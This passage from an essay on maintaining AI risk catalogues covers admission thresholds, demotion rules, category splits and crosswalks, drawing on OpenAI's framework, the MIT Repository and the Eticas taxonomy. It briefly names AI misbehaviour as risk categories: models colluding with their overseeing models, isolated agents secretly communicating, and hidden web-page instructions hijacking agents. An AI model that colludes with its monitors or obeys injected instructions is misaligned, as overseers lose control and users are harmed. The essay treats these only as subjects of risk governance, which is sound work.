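OpenAI argues that a high bar for tracking ensures that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Each category OpenAI tracks also requires a lot of work, so if it tracked 40, it would probably test them only superficially. Frequent false alarms would make it easier for executives to dismiss a real one.

The case for leniency starts from the requirement that a risk meet all five criteria. If an important risk has a 70% chance of meeting each criterion, and the criteria are independent, it has only a 17% chance ($0.7^5$) of meeting all five. Requiring only four would raise its chance of qualifying to 53%.

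The table applies these made-up figures to 210 candidates, of which 10 are important:

| Rule | Important risks admitted | Unimportant risks admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Meet all five criteria | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Meet at least four | 5.3 | 6.2 |

The strict rule produces a short, accurate list that omits most of the important risks. The lenient rule catches three times as many important risks, but more than half of its entries are a waste of effort. Real criteria aren't independent, so the exact numbers mean little, but tightening any of these rules involves the same trade-off.

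Whether it is worse to list a risk unnecessarily or to miss a real one depends on how much work an entry requires, and an entry in a research database requires far less than one in a developer's framework. It therefore makes sense to keep both a strict list and a lenient one, as OpenAI does with its two kinds of category, provided that risks can move between them.

### Three risks under two sets of rules

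Coordinated action by many agents, grief at the loss of an AI companion, and AI welfare are good test cases for strict and lenient rules because they differ in many ways. The strict rules are OpenAI's five criteria. The lenient rule is constructed from the International Risk Governance Council's work, since the council doesn't publish an admission test. The lenient rule admits a risk that is new or has appeared in new conditions, if there is a credible account of significant harm and at least one of the council's 12 factors is present.

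| Criterion | Coordinated agents | Grief over a companion | AI welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Not at the required scale | Disputed |
| Measurable | Partly | Yes, through surveys | No agreed test |
| Severe | Possibly, through a cyberattack | No | Outside the definition |
| Net new | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Possibly | Yes, people feel it at once | Unclear |
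| **OpenAI's rules** | **Research Category at most** | **Not listed** | **Not listed** |
| **Lenient rule** | **Listed** | **Listed** | **Listed** |

These are judgements, and OpenAI might reach different ones. Coordinated agents come closest to qualifying for full tracking. A tester could put many supposedly isolated agents in a sealed environment and see whether they find a way to communicate. It is less clear that the result would closely follow the chance of a disaster, as OpenAI's definition of "measurable" requires. One Research Category, undermining safeguards, already includes collusion between a model and the models that oversee it, but that is a narrower problem than hundreds of agents attacking an outside company.

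Grief over losing an AI companion fails the stricter rule on scale, because thousands of Reddit posts describe real distress but not thousands of deaths or grave injuries. It easily passes the lenient rule, because bereavement is familiar, the conditions are new, and some users are much more vulnerable than others.

AI welfare fails the strict rules for a different reason. OpenAI defines severe harm by injury to people and damage to the economy, so evidence that AI systems suffer could never meet the definition. Under the lenient rule, a maintainer would include AI welfare only if they found at least one account of AI sentience credible.

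The EU code falls somewhere between the two. Its examples of risks to consider include public mental health and non-human welfare, so a signatory has some reason to look at all three cases, though it doesn't have to keep them. Grief might not qualify because it isn't specific to the most advanced models, since people grew attached to much simpler programs.

A company can act on a risk that it leaves off its strict list. OpenAI tests for emotional reliance outside the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic took a precaution for the welfare of its models without having a threshold for it. But an outsider who sees only the strict list may conclude that the other risks need no action.

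### A decision rule

A simple calculation can replace some of the argument about strictness. It is an illustration, not a rule that any catalogue uses. Track a risk until the next edition if

$$p \times A > C$$

where $p$ is the chance that the risk will matter before the next edition, $A$ is the loss that early attention would avert if it did, and $C$ is the cost of tracking it until then.

$A$ is the part of the loss that early attention would prevent. If a disaster would cost $1 billion and early attention would prevent 2% of that, $A$ is $20 million. A terrible risk that nobody can do anything about may therefore deserve less tracking than a moderate one with a cheap remedy, although research into a remedy could still be worthwhile.

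Suppose that $p$ is 5% and $A$ is $20 million, so that tracking is worth $1 million. The rule then gives a different answer for each level of effort:

| Form of tracking | Cost until the next edition | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|
| An entry in a database | $500 | Yes |
| A regular review of incidents and complaints | $50,000 | Yes |
| Tests on every new model | $3 million | No |

Estimates of $p$ for new risks can easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so the value of tracking could be anywhere from $100,000 to $10 million, with $p$ at 50% at the top of that range. The regular review is worth its cost across the whole range, but the tests are worth theirs only near the top. The reasonable choice is to start the review now and use it to improve the estimate.

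Fast-moving risks need a correction, because $p$ covers the whole period until the next edition and not only the present. Let $h$ be the current monthly chance that the risk will matter, $T$ the number of months until the next edition, and $d$ the number of months in which the monthly chance doubles. The average monthly chance over the period is then $h$ multiplied by

$$M = \frac{d}{T \ln 2}\left(2^{T/d} - 1\right)$$

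and the total chance is $p = 1 - e^{-hTM}$.

If the monthly chance of harm stays at 0.5%, the chance $p$ of harm before a yearly list is next revised is about 6%. If the monthly chance doubles every four months, its average over the year is $M = 3.4$ times today's level, and $p$ is about 18%. For a list revised every three months, $M$ is only 1.3. A maintainer who revises a list once a year and judges each risk by today's danger will therefore underrate fast-moving risks by a wide margin, even if every estimate is correct on the day it is made. Doubling can't continue for long, and the danger may grow more slowly than the capability behind it, so the formula is best for periods of a year or less.

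The rule has two limitations. It treats one large loss as equivalent to many small ones with the same total, so anyone who wants extra protection against extinction or other irreversible outcomes has to give them extra weight in $A$. It also needs a common unit, so including AI welfare requires a value judgment about how much the suffering of a possible mind matters.

### Demotion and removal

A list that only grows will eventually take too much work to use. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI shortened its list in several ways. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities down to a Research Category because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so the danger can't be fully studied in the open. It also split "model autonomy" into parts, keeping self-improvement as a tracked category and moving long-range autonomy and autonomous replication down a tier because their threat models weren't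 mature enough.

OpenAI said that nuclear risks were probably substantially more severe and that it would prioritise research on them, so none of these moves means that it thought the danger had become small. The reason for a demotion should appear next to the change, so that readers don't mistake the demotion for a sign that the risk is small.

In the 2025 edition of its list, OWASP merged server-side request forgery into the broader category of broken access control. Persuasion is a third case, in which OpenAI moved responsibility for the risk to other policies and teams.

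The decision rule can help determine when to demote a risk, with two precautions. The first is to estimate $p$ as the chance of trouble if tracking stopped. If safeguards are working, there will be few incidents, and $p$ may look low enough to justify dropping the risk. For example, an aviation regulator wouldn't stop inspections because inspected aircraft rarely crash.

The second precaution is to make removal harder than admission. Suppose the ratio of benefit to cost, $pA/C$, is 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.8 at four successive reviews. With a single threshold of 1, the maintainers would add the risk, drop it, add it again and drop it again, and testers would have to stop and restart each time. If removal requires a ratio below 0.5 at two reviews in a row, the risk stays on the list throughout. The extra cost is small because a risk near the threshold is nearly worth tracking.

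Four rules would cover most cases:

1. Move a risk to a cheaper form of tracking before removing it, unless it duplicates another entry.
2. Remove it only after two reviews find that the benefit is well below the cost.
3. If another team or policy takes over, name it and state what it will monitor.
4. Publish the reason and the evidence that would bring the risk back.

Publishing the reasons for a change lets outsiders judge whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind and xAI both weakened some commitments in 2025 without clear justification. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in 2026, it explained its reasoning at length, so people who disagree with the decision can respond to the reasons for it. OpenAI has promised a public changelog for its Frontier Governance Framework, with reasons for important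 changes within 30 days and an assessment at least once a year.

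## Adding new risks while keeping categories stable

Every time maintainers add, remove or redefine a category, the new edition of a catalogue becomes harder to compare with the old one. Maintainers who never change their categories avoid this problem, but they describe new dangers in old terms. Maintainers can reduce both problems by changing entries often but categories rarely, and by recording each category change so that readers can trace it.

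### The value and cost of stability

A trend is meaningful only if the category stays the same throughout. The apparent rise in mentions of multi-agent risks, for example, may only reflect when the MIT Repository's team created the category.

Laws, audits and tests also refer to categories by name. Changing a few words in Annex III of the EU AI Act can bring a company's product under the rules for high-risk systems or release it from them. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) link one risk, the leaking of personal information, to seven outside frameworks. Whenever one of these frameworks changes, someone at Eticas, the auditing company where they work, has to recheck the link by hand.

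But if the categories never change, a new threat can grow unnoticed within an existing one. Suppose a category receives 100 incident reports a year, and reports of a new kind of attack within it grow fivefold, from two to ten. The total rises to 108, which is well within the variation expected by chance (a standard deviation of about 10), so the category's trend looks flat.

Broad categories also look better covered than their parts. If a category includes $k$ separate dangers, and each framework has an independent chance $q$ of mentioning each one, the category's mention rate is

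$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

If four dangers each appear in only 20% of frameworks, independently of one another, then 59% of frameworks mention at least one of them. This is close to the 60% for the Repository's subdomain on cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. In practice, authors who mention one weapon probably mention others too, which lowers the combined rate, though never below the rate for any single danger.

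### Tests for a taxonomy

Researchers in information systems, who study how organisations use computing, have a standard method for building taxonomies. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions $D_i$, each with at least two characteristics $C_{ij}$:

$$T = \{D_i,\ i = 1,\dots,n \mid D_i = \{C_{ij},\ j = 1,\dots,k_i;\ k_i \ge 2\}\}$$

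One definition of a taxonomy requires every object to have exactly one characteristic in each dimension. The Repository's causal taxonomy fits this definition. It has three dimensions with three values each, which gives 27 possible combinations. The domain taxonomy doesn't fit, because a risk can span several domains, although Slattery and colleagues file each entry under only one.

Nickerson and colleagues set five conditions for a useful taxonomy:

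- **Concise:** it has few enough categories for people to understand and apply.
- **Robust:** it has enough categories to separate objects that differ in important ways.
- **Comprehensive:** every known object has a place.
- **Extendible:** its maintainers can add categories when new kinds of object appear.
- **Explanatory:** an object's category tells the reader something useful about it.

The first two conditions tend to conflict. The domain taxonomy is concise, and it has proved extendible because the team added multi-agent risks at the end of the last domain without renumbering anything. It is less robust because it puts malware and nerve gas in the same subdomain.

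How finely a taxonomy should divide its subject depends on who will use it. Nickerson and colleagues therefore advise first choosing a *meta-characteristic*, a general property from which all the categories should follow. An auditor might group risks by how to test for them and a regulator by who suffers the harm, so they could reasonably split different categories.

The method also includes *ending conditions*, which tell the designers when to stop revising. *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops* (2026), which uses them to classify beginner programmers' misunderstandings, lists six objective ones, including that the researchers have examined every object or a representative sample, and that the last round of revision didn't add, merge or split any categories. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) adds the condition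 that the latest year's datasets have produced nothing new, which would suit fast-moving risks.

Broad categories make these conditions too easy to meet, so before stopping, a maintainer should also check whether the entries in each category still have enough in common.

Designers can resume work on a taxonomy after they have stopped. *An update for taxonomy designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 164 articles and revised the method so that designers can re-enter it at four points. They can reconsider the intended users, the meta-characteristic or the way they look for categories, or go straight to changing the categories. Someone who only wants to rename a category can start at the last point without examining every object again.

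Only 48% of the 160 articles that built a taxonomy clearly reported their ending conditions. Researchers still use the original method, for example in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026).

### Ways to change a category

Kundisch and colleagues list operations such as adding, renaming, splitting, merging and deleting. The six changes below are the most relevant to a risk catalogue, and they affect comparisons differently.

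| Change | Example | Effect on comparisons with earlier editions |
|---|---|---|
| Add an example | List voice cloning under fraud | Small, though coders may recognise cases they would have missed before |
| Widen a definition | Extend leaks of personal data to include trade secrets | Breaks the trend, and nobody may notice if the name stays the same |
| Split a category | Separate cyberattacks from weapons | Readers can rebuild the old total, but the parts have no history until someone recodes old entries |
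| Merge two categories | Combine two kinds of bias | Readers can calculate the new total for past editions, but later editions lose detail |
| Add a category | Create one for multi-agent risks | Neighbouring categories may shrink, and older documents show false zeros until someone recodes them |
| Retire a category | Drop a duplicate | The trend ends, and old references fail unless the identifier leads to a successor |

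Eticas has widened a definition in this way. Galdon Clavell and colleagues used version 2.0.0 of the Eticas taxonomy and published benchmark results to grade a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on leaks of personal information. The model revealed email addresses in 0% of trials when given no example of such a leak, 51% when given one and 84% when given three. A subcategory's grade depends on its worst result, so the model got an E, the lowest grade.

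Version 3.0.0 has a broader subcategory that also covers confidential business information. Because the worst result sets the grade, extra checks can lower an unchanged model's grade but never raise it. Comparing grades from the two versions directly could therefore suggest that a model got worse when it hadn't. Eticas guards against this by recording which version of the taxonomy each audit used.

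### New category or new example

Nickerson and colleagues suggest using a taxonomy to decide whether a new object is entirely new, a significant variation, or a repeat of something familiar. Three questions can turn this into a test for risks:

1. Does the harm have a different cause?
2. Does it affect different people?
3. Does it need a different remedy?

If all the answers are no, an example under the existing category is enough. If the remedy and at least one other answer differ, the risk should have its own category. In all other cases, it can be a named sub-entry. These cut-offs are a suggestion, not an established standard. They give the most weight to the remedy because people use catalogues as checklists, and a team that already has the right safeguard loses little if the risk is listed under an existing category.

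| Possible new risk | Compared with | Cause | People harmed | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with a cloned voice | Other fraud | Much the same | Same | Much the same, such as calling back on a known number | Example |
| Hidden instructions in a web page | Instructions typed by a user | Same weakness in the model | Different, often the user | Overlapping, such as limiting what an agent may do | Sub-entry |
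| Deskilling | Trusting AI's mistakes | Different, since even correct answers can cause it | Users, and later anyone who needs their skills | Different, such as regular practice without AI | New category |
| Collusion between agents | Attacks on a single system | Different, since it arises from interaction | Often outsiders | Different, such as monitoring communication between agents | New category |

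Deskilling easily passes the test, because warning an accountant that chatbots make mistakes doesn't stop them from forgetting how to do the work. The Repository has no separate subdomain for deskilling.

Any two risks will look different when described in enough detail. To limit needless distinctions, a catalogue's maintainers can require two reviewers to independently name a safeguard that works for one risk but fails for the other.

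Eticas has a stricter rule for auditors. Its staff split a risk if assessing it would take two different methods, and merge two risks if they would always test them together. The rule still leaves room for judgement. Staff check separately whether a model reveals personal data that someone has typed in and whether it reveals data memorised in training. The worst severity rating starts at a 60% leak rate for the first check and 30% for the second, but both belong to the same subcategory.

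### Two taxonomies built to change

In July 2026, the Eticas taxonomy had 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 active subcategories. Each entry is either "emerging" or "established". To become established, an entry needs a stable definition, links to outside frameworks, and a list of the ways the risk can appear. Of the 70 subcategories, 32 had met this standard.

Eticas added agentic AI to version 1.1 of its catalogue as an emerging category with seven subcategories. It promoted the category to established in version 1.2, after its staff had linked it to outside frameworks and tried some tests. Until then, users could rely on the established categories without dealing with an unfinished one. Eticas also keeps its retired entries, including 25 subcategories, and redirects their old identifiers so that someone reading an old audit can find the current equivalent.

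The main weakness is that the emerging entries aren't public. They include a whole category on overreliance and deskilling. Outsiders can't criticise its detailed definitions, use them in their own research, or see how long it has been held back. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say withholding these entries prevents premature publication. But Eticas sells audits and keeps most of its testing methods private, so it also has a commercial reason for secrecy.

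Kumarage and colleagues' taxonomy of strategic-reasoning risks instead uses permanent numbers. Each category has a code in the form RISK-XX, and each subcategory adds two digits. A new category can take the next free number, so the existing codes stay the same. Kumarage and colleagues say that people can add categories without changing the software that generates and scores the tests.

Adding a category still requires someone to define it, decide which kinds of scenario would reveal the behaviour, and write two or three starting examples for each kind. It can also change a model's overall score even when the model's behaviour hasn't changed. If a model misbehaves in 20% of tests in each of seven equally weighted categories, and in 60% of tests in a new eighth category, its overall rate rises from 20% to 25%. Testers can avoid confusion by continuing to report the average for the original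 seven.

### Provisional diagnoses in psychiatry

Psychiatrists have kept a public watch list for decades. The DSM-5, the diagnostic manual that the American Psychiatric Association published in 2013, lists eight "conditions for further study" in a separate chapter, including caffeine use disorder and internet gaming disorder. Each has proposed criteria so that researchers in different places can study the same condition, but clinicians aren't supposed to use these criteria for diagnosis. The separation matters because a diagnosis can affect a patient's medication, insurance and legal position.

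Some conditions do later become full diagnoses. Binge eating disorder, listed in an appendix for further study in the 1994 edition, became one in 2013. Persistent complex bereavement disorder, one of the eight from 2013, followed in the 2022 revision, with revised criteria and a new name, prolonged grief disorder. These changes took 19 and 9 years, which would be far too slow for most AI risks.

Attenuated psychosis syndrome shows why a provisional list can be useful. People with this condition have mild symptoms that sometimes develop into psychosis. Some psychiatrists wanted to make it a full diagnosis so that patients could get help early. Others feared that doctors would give antipsychotic drugs to young people who would never become psychotic. Field trials didn't establish that clinicians could diagnose it reliably, and the association put it in the chapter for further study. Similarly,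 if a regulator requires tests for a poorly defined AI risk, companies may spend a lot of money on tests that measure nothing useful.

The comparison with the DSM is limited because psychiatrists can examine many patients with a proposed condition, whereas a catalogue's maintainers may have only one incident to study. A psychiatric condition is also less likely than an AI capability to change completely between editions. But the DSM's practice of publishing provisional criteria would work just as well for AI risks, and it avoids the secrecy of the Eticas list.

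### Splitting cyberattacks from weapons

The Repository's subdomain "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" is a good candidate for a split because it combines risks that work differently. Malware exploits flaws in software, and a cyberattack mainly harms people who depend on the affected computers. A biological weapon requires pathogens and laboratory work, and an engineered disease can harm anyone exposed to it. Patching software does not stop someone from ordering dangerous DNA, so the remedies differ too. OpenAI and the EU's code of practice already list cyber risks separately from biological and chemical ones.

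"Mass harm" describes the size of the damage, not how it comes about, so it would work better as a severity label that coders could attach to any risk. Some entries may mention mass harm without an explanation of how it would happen, so the split needs a third category for unspecified means.

#### What the single rate hides

In the recount, 43 of the 72 codable documents mention the subdomain. That count alone doesn't show how many of them discuss cyberattacks, weapons or both. The expert ratings have the same problem, since they cover hacking and pathogens together.

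Suppose that recoding produced these results, which are invented:

| What the document mentions | Documents |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks only | 14 |
| Weapons only | 6 |
| Both | 20 |
| Mass harm by unspecified means only | 3 |
| **Total** | **43** |

The mention rate would then be 47% (34 of 72) for cyberattacks and 36% (26 of 72) for weapons. A reader who saw only the 60% figure would have greatly overestimated the coverage of weapons.

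#### What someone has to recode

The subdomain holds about 5% of the Repository's risks, or roughly 70 to 95 entries after allowing for rounding. At ten minutes per entry, one coder would need 12 to 16 hours. Two people should code the entries independently, which would provide some of the missing evidence on whether coders agree.

The coders would have to relax the rule that each entry goes in only one subdomain. Some entries probably mention hacking and weapons in the same sentence. Suppose that in ten of the 20 documents that cover both risks, the only relevant entry is one of these. If the coders filed all ten entries under cyberattacks, the share of documents counted as covering weapons would fall from 36% to 22%, purely because of the rule. Allowing two labels for these entries would prevent this.

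The coders should also read the entries under "dangerous capabilities", since that category's definition includes developing weapons and "cyber-offense". Those entries can stay there, but a second label would let someone studying biological weapons find them.

Recoding the subdomain's six incidents would be quick. The team would probably use a language model again to recode the policy documents, because there are far more of them. Nobody can recode the expert ratings, so the team would have to ask the experts again.

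#### The crosswalk

A crosswalk for this split could be very short:

| New category | Version 4 category | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Part of the old category |
| Weapon development or use | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Part of the old category |
| Mass harm by unspecified means | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Part of the old category |
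| All three together | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Same as the old category |

To continue the old mention rate, a reader counts each document once if it mentions any of the three. Where $C$, $W$ and $U$ are the sets of documents that mention each new category, the old rate is

$$\frac{|C \cup W \cup U|}{72} = \frac{43}{72} \approx 60\%$$

Adding the three separate rates gives 87.5%, which is too high because it counts twice the 20 documents that cover both cyberattacks and weapons. The team therefore has to publish the coding for each document as well as the new percentages. Incident totals can be added if each incident has only one label.

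A crosswalk between different organisations' taxonomies is usually less exact. Galdon Clavell and colleagues label each link as exact, close, broader, narrower or related. They found ten links to other frameworks for unequal outcomes across protected groups, of which nine are close and one is to a broader category. They also prefer admitting a gap to claiming a weak match. Their taxonomy covers seven of the 12 risk areas in NIST's generative AI profile directly and four partly, and they list the remaining one, intellectual property, as a gap.

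If recoding everything would take too long, the team can code one sample under both the old and new schemes. Robert Anderson and colleagues at the National Center for Health Statistics did this with a large sample of deaths from 1996, after the United States adopted a new classification of causes of death in 1999. They counted about 30% fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia under the new system, and about 55% more from Alzheimer's disease. Without that comparison, readers could have mistaken the effects of the new coding rules for changes in people's health.

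### Objections to watch lists and frequent versions

Risks on a watch list can end up being ignored. Auditors may check only the established entries, and a company can call a danger "emerging" year after year to avoid paying for safeguards. Provisional entries can stay provisional for a very long time, as they have in psychiatry.

Having a watch list is often better than not having one, because a risk that isn't on it may be missing from the catalogue or hidden in a broad category. The maintainers should give every entry a public definition, a person responsible for it and a review date. After two reviews, they could be required to promote the risk, remove it, or publish a reason for keeping it on the list.

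They also need to keep the list short enough to manage. If the number of entries is steady, the average wait $W$ is the number of entries $N$ divided by the number that leave each year $r$:

$$W = \frac{N}{r}$$

With 20 entries on the list and four decisions a year, the average wait for a decision is five years. To decide within a year, a team has to decide 20 cases a year or keep only four risks on its list.

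Frequent new editions also make work for auditors, who have to know which edition a contract refers to, and for researchers, who have to convert old data. Errors build up if each crosswalk maps only to the previous edition. If 5% of entries are mapped wrongly at each revision, only about 70% will still be mapped correctly after seven revisions ($0.95^7$). Mapping every edition directly to one fixed reference edition keeps errors from building up this way.

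It also helps to separate the parts that change quickly from those that don't. Golpayegani and colleagues developed their vocabulary for the EU AI Act through seven versions of the text. They have one general model of what an AI risk is and how it relates to a use of AI, and a separate vocabulary of specific terms, so they can add a term without rebuilding the model.

A risk catalogue could work in much the same way, updating its watch list and examples monthly but revising its categories only once a year. Users who need stability could follow the yearly edition and cite it by number. After an incident as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, the maintainers could add a new risk to the watch list the same day and decide on its category at the next yearly revision.
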